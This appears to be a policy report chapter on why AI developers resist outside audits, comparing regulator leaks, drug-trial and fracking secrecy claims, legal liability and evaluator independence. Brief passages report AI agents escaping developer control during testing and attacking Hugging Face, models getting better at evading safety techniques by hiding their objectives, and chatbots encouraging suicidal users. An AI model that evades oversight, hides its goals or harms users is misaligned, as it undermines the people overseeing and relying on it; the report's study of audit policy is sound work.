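Hackers have stolen company secrets from regulators several times. In December 2020, hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and took documents about the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. Some of the documents, including emails, appeared online the next month, and the agency said somebody had altered some of the emails first. In 2016, hackers broke into the filing system of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and took companies' unpublished earnings reports. The commission later alleged that traders used the reports to make $4.1 million.

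The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator, told Congress in April 2025 that hackers had read emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase and BNY then cut back on sending it information electronically. Banks could change how they delivered their records but still had to be examined, whereas a developer that volunteers for an audit can stop taking part.

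Agencies also release secrets by mistake. In a 1993 Oregon case cited in the Justice Department's guide, officials had accidentally given a chemical formula to someone who requested records, and a court ordered that person not to pass it on. Such an order can work when one known person has the secret, but no court could have recovered the leaked LLaMA weights.

People can also take secrets with them when they change jobs. The field is small, and staff move between government, research and industry. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, had contributors who have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that handles incident reports. Nothing suggests that any of them misused a secret. But if an official who had read one developer's training methods later joined a rival, the developer would find it hard to prove where the rival got an idea. The Trade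 Secrets Act refers to people who *are* officials or employees, so it fits former officials poorly, though ordinary trade secret law would still apply.

Model weights need more protection than the law can give. A rival that steals a pesticide formula still needs a factory and permission to sell the product, but a thief with enough computers can run a stolen model at once. The threat of a one-year prison sentence would also do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. Regulators can avoid much of the risk by not holding a copy of the weights. Training methods fall between pesticide formulas and weights, because legal penalties help protect them but the company still has to limit who sees them.

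The law can protect incident logs, risk assessments and meeting records well enough from competitors, especially since these records lose value as new models replace old ones. But under the chemical law, EPA must hand over confidential information when a court orders it to. A developer that fears a lawsuit more than a competitor would want rules closer to those for banks, which keep privileged documents privileged even after an examiner has read them.

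## Overbroad secrecy claims in drug trials and fracking

The EPA fully rejected more than a quarter of the chemical companies' secrecy claims it checked. Drug companies made similar claims about clinical trials, as did oil and gas companies about the chemicals they pump into wells. Outsiders later tested some of these claims by obtaining the documents or by changing the terms of disclosure and watching how companies responded.

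### Tamiflu's missing trial reports

In the 2000s governments stockpiled Tamiflu, Roche's influenza pill, partly because they expected it to prevent complications such as pneumonia. The Cochrane Collaboration, a network of researchers who review medical evidence, supported that expectation in 2006. Its finding relied on an analysis of ten company-sponsored trials, only two of which had been published in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

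In 2009 a Japanese paediatrician, Keiji Hayashi, pointed out that the reviewers had not seen the other eight trials for themselves. When they asked Roche for the data, the company first refused and then sent a selection of files. The reviewers warned that their 2006 finding "may be unreliable".

The reviewers wanted the clinical study reports, which drug companies write for regulators. A report can run to thousands of pages and covers how the company planned a trial, what it did and what happened to the patients. A journal article covers the same trial in about ten pages. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012), written by three of the reviewers, describes their failed attempts to get the reports. Roche had offered some data on condition that they signed a confidentiality agreement and kept the agreement itself secret. Roche also said that another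 group was already doing a similar analysis and that the reviewers had all the detail they needed, but neither of these reasons concerns what a rival might learn.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the whole EU, gave the reviewers parts of the reports in 2011. Roche agreed to release the full reports in 2013, more than three years after the first request. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used the full reports to analyse 20 trials of Tamiflu and 26 of a similar drug, Relenza. Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The reviewers found no reduction in hospital admissions and no reliable evidence that the drug prevented serious complications. About one extra person vomited for every 22 adults who took it.

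Other researchers disputed parts of this. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a Roche-funded analysis that found patients with laboratory-confirmed influenza recovered about one day sooner with the drug. It found no benefit in patients who turned out to have a different illness, whom the Cochrane reviewers had included in their main estimate. The two estimates of how much sooner patients recovered are therefore fairly close. In 2023, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* drew on the released reports, which the *British Medical Journal* keeps in an open database, and again found no clear reduction in hospital admissions.

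Rivals already knew what was in Tamiflu, and patents prevented them from selling copies. They could have learned something about trial design from Roche's trial reports, but very little about how to make the drug. Doctors and governments had much more to learn, since the reports weakened one of the main arguments for stockpiling Tamiflu.

### Which antidepressant trials companies published

Tamiflu could have been an unusual case. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues looked for the same problem across 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. *Reporting bias in clinical trials* (Mitra-Majumdar and Kesselheim, 2022) calls the study "seminal". Companies have to give the FDA the results of all the trials they register with it, so Turner's team could compare the FDA's files with what doctors read in journals.

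| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published accurately | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) looked positive, whereas 38 of the 74 trials in the FDA's files (51%) were positive. The drugs still worked better than placebos on average, but the published trials made the effect look about a third larger than it was.

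The companies mostly did not have to claim that these trials were secret, because nobody could make them publish. In the study, 3% of the positive trials went unpublished, compared with 61% of the others. Commercial secrecy explains almost none of this gap. A rival could learn much the same from either kind of trial, so a company worried about revealing its methods should withhold both at about the same rate. Journals' preference for exciting results may explain part of the gap.

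Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*. Reporting had improved, but journals still presented the drugs too favourably.

### Europe's publication policy

EMA began releasing trial reports on request in 2010. In 2013 AbbVie sued to stop the release of reports on its arthritis drug Humira, and InterMune, a smaller firm, sued over a lung drug. In both cases a competitor had asked for the documents, so rivals did want them. A court blocked the releases, but a higher court overturned that decision within the year. AbbVie dropped its case in 2014 after EMA accepted some redactions, and InterMune later dropped its own, so the courts never ruled on whether the reports were secret.

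EMA then started publishing reports without waiting for a request. The policy covers applications from January 2015 onwards, and the first reports appeared in October 2016. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the agency publishes the study reports, summaries of the evidence, trial plans and statistical methods. Companies remove details that could identify patients. They can also propose to black out commercial secrets, but they have to justify each redaction, and EMA generally does not consider clinical data secret. The policy does not cover the parts of an application that describe how the company makes the drug.

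In the first year, EMA published 54 applications, which came to 1.3 million pages. Companies claimed commercial secrets in 28 of the applications, and EMA accepted at least one claim in 19. The accepted redactions affected 134 pages, or about one in 10,000. EMA accepted 24% of the redactions that companies proposed. It rejected 345, most often because the company had not justified the claim well enough (216 cases) or because the information was already public (172 cases). It rejected some for more than one reason.

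Companies made fewer secrecy claims about COVID-19 medicines. *Policy 0070 relaunch* (Quigley, 2023) reports that they made such claims in only 7 of 46 applications, and that EMA accepted claims in 3. The redactions affected 21 pages and covered details of manufacturing and laboratory tests, as well as products that the company had stopped developing. Companies may have learned which claims EMA would reject, although they were also under unusual public pressure during the pandemic.

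### The 2020 rulings and the evidence of harm

Two more companies sued EMA over its decisions to release documents on request. PTC Therapeutics wanted to withhold a clinical study report on a human medicine, and MSD Animal Health wanted to withhold toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine. Both argued that the law should presume each report confidential in full. They lost in 2018 and again on appeal in January 2020.

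The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020) summarises the reasoning. EMA is allowed, but not required, to presume that a type of document is confidential, and it can check each document individually instead. Before EMA decides, a company that objects has to identify the passages that worry it and explain how their release would harm it. A general warning that somebody might misuse the data is not enough. PTC had not given this explanation in time, and the judges gave no weight to witness statements that arrived after the decision.

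EMA stressed that the companies had not established any harm to their commercial interests, but this does not mean that publication is harmless. The companies lost partly because they explained themselves too little and too late, and the judges were considering a future risk rather than what rivals had done.

It is hard to tell whether publication has hurt companies since then, because a rival that saved a year by copying a trial design would have no reason to announce it. Drug companies have continued to apply to EMA, but the European market is so valuable that they would probably accept some harm to stay in it. The best evidence is indirect. When companies had to identify the exact sentences that would damage them, they named very few, and usually failed to persuade EMA about those.

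### The fracking registry

Fracking means pumping fluid into rock at high pressure to crack it and release oil or gas. The fluid is mostly water, with sand to hold the cracks open and small amounts of chemicals that kill bacteria, prevent corrosion or reduce friction. People who lived near wells wanted to know what these chemicals were in case they reached the drinking water.

In 2011 the Ground Water Protection Council and the Interstate Oil and Gas Compact Commission set up FracFocus, a public website where companies report the contents of the fracking fluid used in each well. Neither body is independent of the industry. Trickey, Hadjimichael and Sanghavi (2020), in *Public reporting of hydraulic fracturing chemicals in the USA, 2011–18*, counted at least 59% of the commission's members as part of the oil and gas industry or suppliers to it. Reporting was voluntary at first, but many states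 now require it.

A company fills in one form per well and gives a standard identification number for each chemical. If it considers a chemical a trade secret, it can write "proprietary" instead of the number. Regulators seldom check these claims. *Legal Fractures in Chemical Disclosure Laws* (2013) notes that public records laws do not apply to FracFocus, so a landowner often cannot challenge a claim unless the company also reported to the state.

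EPA's *Analysis of Hydraulic Fracturing Fluid Data from the FracFocus Chemical Disclosure Registry* (2015) examined forms for wells fractured between January 2011 and February 2013. Companies withheld the identities of 11% of the ingredients they listed, and more than 70% of forms had at least one ingredient withheld. *Hydraulic fracturing chemicals reporting* (Konschnik and Dayalu, 2016) analysed 96,449 forms and found that withholding had increased since 2013. Inside Climate News' *What Chemicals Are Used in Fracking?* gives the study's rate for forms filed between 2013 and April 2015 as 16.5%. Differences between states' legal requirements seemed to have no effect on withholding.

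The share of forms with at least one secrecy claim continued to rise, from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022, according to *Increases in trade secret designations in hydraulic fracturing fluids* (Underhill, Allison and colleagues, 2024). Some of the new claims may be genuine, because companies have been developing special coatings for the sand. But the companies decide what to call a secret, and they risk little by making a false claim.

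### Listing chemicals without revealing the recipe

The companies mainly argued that rivals could copy their products. Halliburton, for example, sells a corrosion inhibitor called HAI-404M, which contains methanol, isopropanol and several other chemicals. An ordinary form lists these next to the product's name, so a rival can see much of the recipe. FracFocus also offered a form that lists the products in one place and all the chemicals in another. A reader can see that the well contains methanol but not which product it came from. The industry calls this the "systems approach".

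Konschnik and Dayalu found that companies using these unlinked lists withheld only about a quarter as much. The drop suggests that some secrecy claims came from a sincere fear of copying, since the new form should have made no difference if that fear were just an excuse. The claims that remained suggest that some secrecy had a different cause, although the form may not have removed the risk of copying completely.

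However, very few companies had tried the new form, and all had done so voluntarily. Trickey and colleagues found only 1,036 unlinked lists among 73,899 forms from this early period. The companies that chose the new form may have been those that wanted to disclose more. Baker Hughes, one of the largest suppliers, promised in 2014 to reveal all its ingredients and adopted unlinked lists to do so.

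In 2016 FracFocus made the unlinked list the default, although companies could still choose the old form. More than half of the new forms used it, which gave researchers a much better test. The effect soon disappeared:

| Period | Old forms with something withheld | Unlinked forms with something withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Before April 2016 | 91% | 56% |
| July–September 2016 | 93% | 76% |
| October–December 2018 | 85% | 88% |

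These figures are not directly comparable with Konschnik and Dayalu's, which appear to count ingredients. If a company that withholds 4 of 20 ingredients switches to an unlinked list and withholds only 1, its share of withheld ingredients falls fourfold, from 20% to 5%, but Trickey's team would still count the form as withholding something. The team counted forms this way because one "proprietary" entry can hide several chemicals. So companies may still have been withholding fewer ingredients per form in 2018, even though the share of forms withholding something had returned to normal.

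Trickey and colleagues also followed companies that had never used unlinked lists before 2016. The share of forms with something withheld fell from 92% to 78% among the 33 companies that switched completely, and from 98% to 95% among the 50 that stayed with the old form. This difference supports the idea that unlinking removed a real worry for some companies. But the companies chose whether to switch, and even those that did withheld something on most of their forms.

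The remaining claims may have been honest. According to Trellis, Halliburton took "strong exception" to the view that unlinked lists make the risk of exposing secrets very low. A company that doubts such lists protect its secrets could sincerely keep withholding chemicals. Others may have withheld them out of habit or because a supplier insisted.

Some companies may have wanted to avoid naming a toxic chemical, and an unlinked list doesn't help them do that. The data on particular chemicals are mixed. Acrylamide, which can damage nerves, appeared on 31% of unlinked lists but only 11% of old forms. This is what we would expect if companies had been protecting a recipe and were willing to name the chemical once nobody could connect it to a product. But ethylene glycol, which can damage the kidneys, appeared on 36% of unlinked lists and 50% of old forms. These differences may also have arisen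 because companies used different chemicals in different wells.

California's results suggest that the legal rule mattered more than the format of disclosure. From 2016 the state required companies to disclose every chemical on an unlinked list, even those they considered trade secrets. Companies withheld nothing on the state's 370 FracFocus forms. In Virginia, where companies also used only unlinked lists, they withheld information on 49% of forms. Companies could evidently fracture wells under full disclosure, although they may have kept their most secret products out of California. Underhill and colleagues add that a company can still obtain trade secret status there in some circumstances.

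### Wyoming's unchecked claims

In 2010 Wyoming became the first state to require companies to tell regulators which fracking chemicals they used. Tom Doll, the official in charge, promised that secrecy would be "a rare exception". Inside Climate News' *Two Companies Seek Trade Secret Status for Fracking Fluids in Wyoming* reported that most companies he had heard from were willing to make the information public. But Earthjustice's *Disclosing Fracking Chemicals In Wyoming* reports that the state later approved about 50 secrecy requests covering more than 190 chemicals.

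Environmental groups asked Wyoming for the names of fracking chemicals, and the state refused. A lower court found the refusal reasonable, but the Wyoming Supreme Court overturned that decision in March 2014. Justice Davis (2014) wrote in *Powder River Basin Resource Council v. Wyoming Oil & Gas Conservation Commission* that the state had to prove the information was secret. The court adopted the same narrow definition of a trade secret as the 1983 FDA ruling.

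The court did not decide whether the name of a single chemical could meet that definition. Halliburton argued that a rival's chemists and geologists could work out a formula without the exact amounts if they knew some of its ingredients, the wells where Halliburton used it and the local geology. The environmental groups disagreed, and both sides had experts. The judges sent the question back to the lower court because the record lacked the evidence to settle it.

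The parties instead settled in January 2015. *Wyoming, Halliburton agree to greater fracking disclosure* (Storrow, 2015) reports that the settlement required companies to tell the state whether anyone had already disclosed the chemical, how they protected the secret, how unusual the chemical was and how a rival could use its name to work out the formula. Companies also had to submit new applications for 128 chemicals, 24 of them Halliburton's. Earthjustice's *Wyoming to Strengthen Fracking Chemical Disclosure in Response to Citizen Pressure* describes the earlier claims as "weakly documented". Earthjustice represented the groups that sued, but the settlement terms support its description, since a regulator should ask these basic questions before approving a claim. The terms do not show how many of the 128 claims were false.

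### What carries over to AI

The table matches the material in these disputes with its closest equivalent in AI.

| Material | What a rival could do with it | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Trial results | Learn about trial design; criticise the drug | Results of safety tests |
| Manufacturing details | Copy part of the process | Training methods |
| Unlinked list of chemicals | Try to guess a recipe | List of training data sources without amounts |
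| No close equivalent | Run the product at once | Model weights |

Turner's comparison would work well for AI developers' safety test results, which are the best match for drug trial results. If a company published nearly all the tests its models passed and few of those they failed, secrecy would be a poor explanation for the missing failures. But Turner's team could make the comparison only because the FDA had a record of the unpublished trials. An AI regulator would need developers to register their tests before running them, or at least to keep a complete list that an auditor could check.

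Regulators could also adapt the idea of unlinked lists, for instance by letting developers report that a safeguard failed without saying how. The fracking data suggest that this option would mainly persuade developers that already wanted to disclose more, such as the invented company Alder, for which secrecy was a large part of the reason to withhold information. Others might use the new format but still omit the same information as before.

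AI developers could probably justify more of their redactions than the one-quarter that EMA accepted from drug companies. EMA was dealing with clinical reports and had already excluded most manufacturing secrets, whereas an AI audit file would mix test results with training methods and ways around safeguards. Drug companies also have patents, which still protect a medicine after its trial results are public. AI developers rely more on secrecy to protect their training methods, so they have more to lose if a regulator publishes too much.

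The comparison is weakest for model weights, because they are the finished product, while a list of fracking chemicals only helps a competitor begin to copy one. Evidence that drug and fracking companies exaggerated their secrecy claims therefore doesn't justify giving an auditor the weights without strong protection, though it is a better reason to doubt a developer that treats its test results and incident logs as equally sensitive.

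## Legal liability for what an audit finds

A failed safety test can be very useful to someone suing the developer, though it is of little use to a rival. The developer may therefore fear what an auditor writes down even if it trusts the auditor to keep its secrets.

### From an audit report to a court case

Suppose an auditor tells a developer in March that its chatbot sometimes encourages suicidal users. In June a user dies, and the family sues in California. The report could hurt the company in several steps:

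1. **Knowledge.** The report proves that the company knew about the hazard by March.
2. **Discovery.** Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and can subpoena outsiders such as the auditor. A confidentiality agreement does not prevent this, though a judge can limit who sees the documents.
3. **Negligence.** A company must take reasonable care against harm it could foresee. The report shows that it could foresee this harm.
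4. **Punitive damages.** These punish the company on top of compensating the family. California allows them for fraud, oppression or malice, which includes consciously disregarding other people's safety. The family must also show that a senior person was involved. Brundage and colleagues recommend sending full audit reports to boards and executives, which is sensible management but would make this easier to prove.
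5. **Misleading statements.** If the company told customers or investors that the product was safe, they can use the report to argue that it misled them.

In March 2018, Google found a bug in its social network Google+ that had exposed users' private data. An internal memo warned that disclosing the bug would attract regulators, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors that its risks had not materially changed. Investors sued after the bug became public, and Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million. Google had found no evidence that anyone misused the data, so the case was largely about what executives knew and did not tell investors.

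Encrypting an audit does little to reduce this legal risk, because the damaging part is the result. It could even help the plaintiff. If a secure enclave signs a failing score together with a fingerprint of the model, the company can hardly argue that the auditor tested a different model or miscopied the score. Encryption would reduce the risk slightly by leaving the auditor with fewer notes and files for a court to demand, but the company's own emails and incident logs would still be open to discovery. The records of any AI agents that helped with the audit might be too, since the National Law Review reports that courts have treated prompts, outputs and activity logs as potential evidence.

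### The cases against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and assisting suicide. British Columbia sued in September, and private plaintiffs have filed dozens of suits, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In response to the states, OpenAI said it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

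Much of the states' argument concerns what OpenAI knew. They cite whistleblowers who had warned of dangers and the company's admissions about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

California followed with a suit on November 16. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and of breaking its own internal policies. An auditor under the FRONTIER Act would similarly check whether a company follows its published safety framework. No court has ruled on these allegations against OpenAI.

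OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state then used the figure against it in the complaint, which shows why a company might regret being candid. The state also complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have held back to limit its liability, but it could also have worried about revealing security flaws.

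The plaintiffs did not need an outside audit to bring these cases, because they could use whistleblowers' accounts, users' conversations and OpenAI's own statements. A developer that refuses audits can therefore still be sued, though refusing may prevent one strong piece of evidence from being created.

Once a document reaches court, a company may struggle to keep it from the public. OpenAI tried to seal the ChatGPT conversations of the teenager behind February's school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which killed eight people and injured 27 (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). On December 3 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release. She allowed narrow redactions, which the plaintiffs had requested, for some identifying details and for advice on making or using weapons (Faisal, *Judge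 Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). A judge who took the same approach to an audit report might release the finding that a safeguard failed and redact the details of how to bypass it.

### What a share offering adds

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its main risks in a prospectus. If the prospectus contains an important falsehood or omission, the company can be liable to investors even if the mistake was honest.

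Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. About 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". The blogger Mowshowitz still thinks the company downplayed the danger (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

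Broad warnings give a company some protection, because investors cannot easily claim later that they were not told. But as the Alphabet case shows, such warnings may not be enough when an auditor finds that a particular risk has already happened. A serious finding shortly before an offering could force the company to rewrite its prospectus or postpone the sale.

This did not stop Anthropic from starting its embedded evaluation with METR in the same month. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also filed a confidential draft prospectus in June. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate the Hugging Face attack. Legal risk may have affected the terms, since OpenAI kept the right to redact the researchers' report, but neither company refused outside review outright.

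### Evidence that liability affects decisions

There is little direct evidence that a frontier developer has refused an outside audit for fear of lawsuits. Contracts between developers and evaluators might provide some, but Brundage and colleagues note that the public rarely sees their terms. The best available evidence is lawyers' advice to companies in general and testimony about Meta's internal research.

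Red teaming means attacking a model to find its flaws. In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke call it essential but warn that it leaves a long paper trail, which could show a court that the company knew about a flaw and did too little. If a company wants to keep the results out of court, they write, "the safest course of action is to not disclose any material" from the tests to regulators or the public, or to disclose only a minimal, general account. A developer that followed this advice would have a strong reason to avoid an audit with published findings.

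Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher who studied the safety of its virtual reality products, wrote to the Senate that he was told entire studies could not go ahead because it would be "risky" for Meta to have the knowledge (Sattizahn, 2025, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn*). He wrote that lawyers also had researchers change studies to collect "less incriminating data" and edited nearly every report he published at the company after 2021. He was one of six whistleblowers who gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. Arturo Béjar, another former Meta employee, told a jury in August 2026 that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*).

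Meta denied that its lawyers edited results and said it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022. It also said there was "nothing controversial" about lawyers advising researchers on privilege, according to a witness's answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). If Sattizahn is right, lawyers blocked research by Meta's own staff, whose findings the company could control, and they would have even more reason to object to an outsider. But the testimony concerns children's safety in virtual reality, so it shows that such a motive is plausible for AI audits, not that it determined the outcome of one.

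### When an audit lowers liability

An audit can also reduce legal risk. A company that finds a flaw and fixes it may prevent the harm, and if someone is hurt anyway, it can show that it took reasonable care.

In an invented example, a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of hurting someone. A court would award $20 million if the company had not known about the flaw, and $100 million if it had known and done nothing. A fix would cut the chance to 1%, and the award would stay at $20 million because the company had acted. The table shows the expected cost to the company, leaving out the auditor's fee.

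| Choice | If the fix costs $1 million | If the fix costs $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| No audit | $2 million | $2 million |
| Audit and fix | $1.2 million | $5.2 million |
| Audit and no fix | $10 million | $10 million |

An audit saves a company money if the problem it finds is cheap to fix, but if the fix is expensive, the company does better by never looking. Liability is therefore likely to deter audits most when a company expects to find problems that it cannot fix cheaply. This particularly affects frontier AI developers, who do not know how to fix some problems without withholding the model.

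Courts can make skipping an audit more expensive by raising the damages against companies that should have checked. If the award rose from $20 million to $60 million, skipping the audit would cost $6 million, and even the expensive fix would be worth it. American courts have long been able to do this. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owner responsible, reasoning that a whole industry can be careless. If AI audits became common, plaintiffs could use the same reasoning against a developer that refused one.

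Insurance could give developers another reason to accept audits. An insurer that cannot see how a company manages its risks has to charge more for the uncertainty or refuse cover. *AI Audits* argues that insurers trust independent findings more than a company's account of itself. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have begun excluding AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. A good audit might therefore help a developer get cover that would otherwise be unavailable. But if an audit finds a hazard and the developer hides it from its insurer, the developer may lose its cover.

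Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for everyday risks of using AI than for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. Anthropic's prospectus supports this. The company warned that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. For the largest risks, then, an audit may do little to help a developer get coverage or better terms from insurers.

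### Legal privilege and the victims' objection

Attorney–client privilege keeps confidential communications out of court if their purpose is to get or give legal advice. Eichen and colleagues think it would probably cover red teaming that a lawyer directs for this purpose, although no court had ruled on the question when they wrote. They suggest running two separate programmes with different testers, one to improve the product and one to advise the lawyers. The retailer Target did this after a data breach, and a court accepted that the lawyers' investigation was privileged.

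Legal privilege works much better for a private test than for an outside audit. The company must limit the results to employees who need them, and it may lose the privilege by showing them to a regulator. If it releases only the favourable findings, it can lose the privilege over the rest. Privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a plaintiff's lawyer can still question an engineer about what the model does. Congress could let developers show privileged documents to a regulator without losing the privilege, as banks already can, but that would not protect anything the regulator published.

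Stronger privilege could also deprive injured people of the evidence they need. An opinion piece in After Babel describes how tobacco companies' lawyers abused privilege to suppress research and accuses Meta's lawyers of using the same methods. Courts can remove the privilege when a client used it to further a crime or fraud. Minnesota obtained thousands of tobacco documents this way in 1998, but only after almost four years of litigation.

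A compromise would protect the auditor's analysis but leave test logs, incident records and the company's response open to discovery. US hospitals have had a privilege of this kind since a 2005 law. They can send analyses of medical errors to a patient safety organisation, and courts generally cannot obtain those analyses, but patients can still get their own medical records. In 2019 the health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals took part, and that 80% of those thought the feedback had helped prevent errors, though this was their opinion rather than a measured fall in injuries. Florida's Supreme Court limited the privilege in 2017, ruling that it did not cover incident reports that state law required hospitals to keep. An AI law could make the same distinction between a voluntary review and a mandatory report.

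### Rewards for reporting problems

Pilots can report their own mistakes without being punished for most of them. In 1974 an airliner crashed into a mountain on its approach to Washington. Another airline's crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier, but their warning had reached only their own colleagues. The aviation regulator then set up a reporting system. Pilots did not trust the regulator with their reports, so from 1976 it had NASA run the system and remove the names. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

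Pilots and other aviation workers have since sent NASA about two million reports. Flying has become much safer in that time, but too much else changed to tell how much the reports contributed. The promise covers only the regulator's penalties, not lawsuits by victims. When families sued over a 2006 Comair crash that killed 49 people, a federal judge refused to recognise a privilege that would have let the airline withhold reports pilots had made under its own similar programme. A scheme like NASA's would suit AI engineers who want to report a failure, but would do less for a company worried about damages.

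Companies that report themselves can also receive lower penalties. Under a policy dating from 1995, the EPA can waive the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and fixes it. The company must still pay back any significant profit it made from the violation. The business scholar Michael Toffel and the legal scholar Jodi Short found in 2011 that companies which reported themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Enforcement also played a part, since their earlier research had found that companies were more likely to report themselves after an inspection or enforcement action.

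The evidence that privilege encourages audits is weaker. Many American states passed laws in the 1990s that kept environmental audits out of court, but a 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no clear sign that companies in those states audited more. AI developers may respond differently from polluters, but this suggests that lower penalties combined with real inspections may encourage audits more than secrecy does.

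Brundage and colleagues are cautious about shielding developers from lawsuits in return for an audit. They think the case for a shield is strongest when customers misuse a system in ways that even the best safeguards could not have stopped. They argue that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off.

### The auditor can be sued too

Auditors also risk legal trouble, whether they approve a system or criticize it. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) gives the example of an auditor who approves the AI system in a self-driving car that later crashes. If auditors had to bear too much of the responsibility, few people would do the work, so the paper suggests legal exemptions or insurance. Brundage and colleagues imagine a developer suing an auditor whose honest findings lowered the developer's share price. Auditors usually have far less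 money than developers, so they may turn down the riskiest models, which most need checking.

Researchers who test a system without its owner's permission have even less protection. A journalist interviewed for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) called the US anti-hacking law "an incredible legal hangover" and the amount of legal work needed for a single tool "insane". Developers can also suspend researchers' accounts for breaking rules meant to stop misuse. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposed protecting independent evaluators from lawsuits and suspensions.

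Developers could do much of this now by promising in writing not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Brundage and colleagues favour such promises and carefully limited laws, but warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable for a harm the audit should have caught. The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem by giving its licensed reviewers immunity in most cases while leaving developers open to lawsuits.

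## Reputation and control over what evaluators publish

A bad finding can hurt a developer even if nobody sues. Customers may switch to a competitor, investors may pay less for its shares, and legislators may quote the finding for years. A developer worried about this can still let evaluators in if it controls what they publish. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outsiders unusual access, and much of the argument shifted to who would edit the reports.

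In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

### Promises of independence

That same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to "pace the frontier". He said outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

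Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the companies were less generous in private talks. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies had sought significant control over publication because findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also feared that evaluators working inside one lab would take what they learned to another. Proposals included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at the same time.

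Barring people from working at two labs suggests a real fear of leaks, since it doesn't soften a report. Having employees watch is more ambiguous, because an observer might prevent a leak but might also discourage staff from telling an evaluator about a problem.

Anthropic and OpenAI both still wanted strict control on October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removes confidential details, and evaluators can say when it has removed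 a lot.

Anthropic's approval right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A new firm may well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic could correct errors before publication and reply to anything it still disputed. Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, and says that labs already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some developers have accepted much looser terms.

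On October 15, Anthropic announced the embedded METR team and said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, which concerns experts, according to Reuters.

### How METR's terms changed

METR had accepted redactions long before these talks. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, its report left out details of an "assurance checklist", some long extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of these omissions affected the report's conclusions or tone. Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a publication that METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

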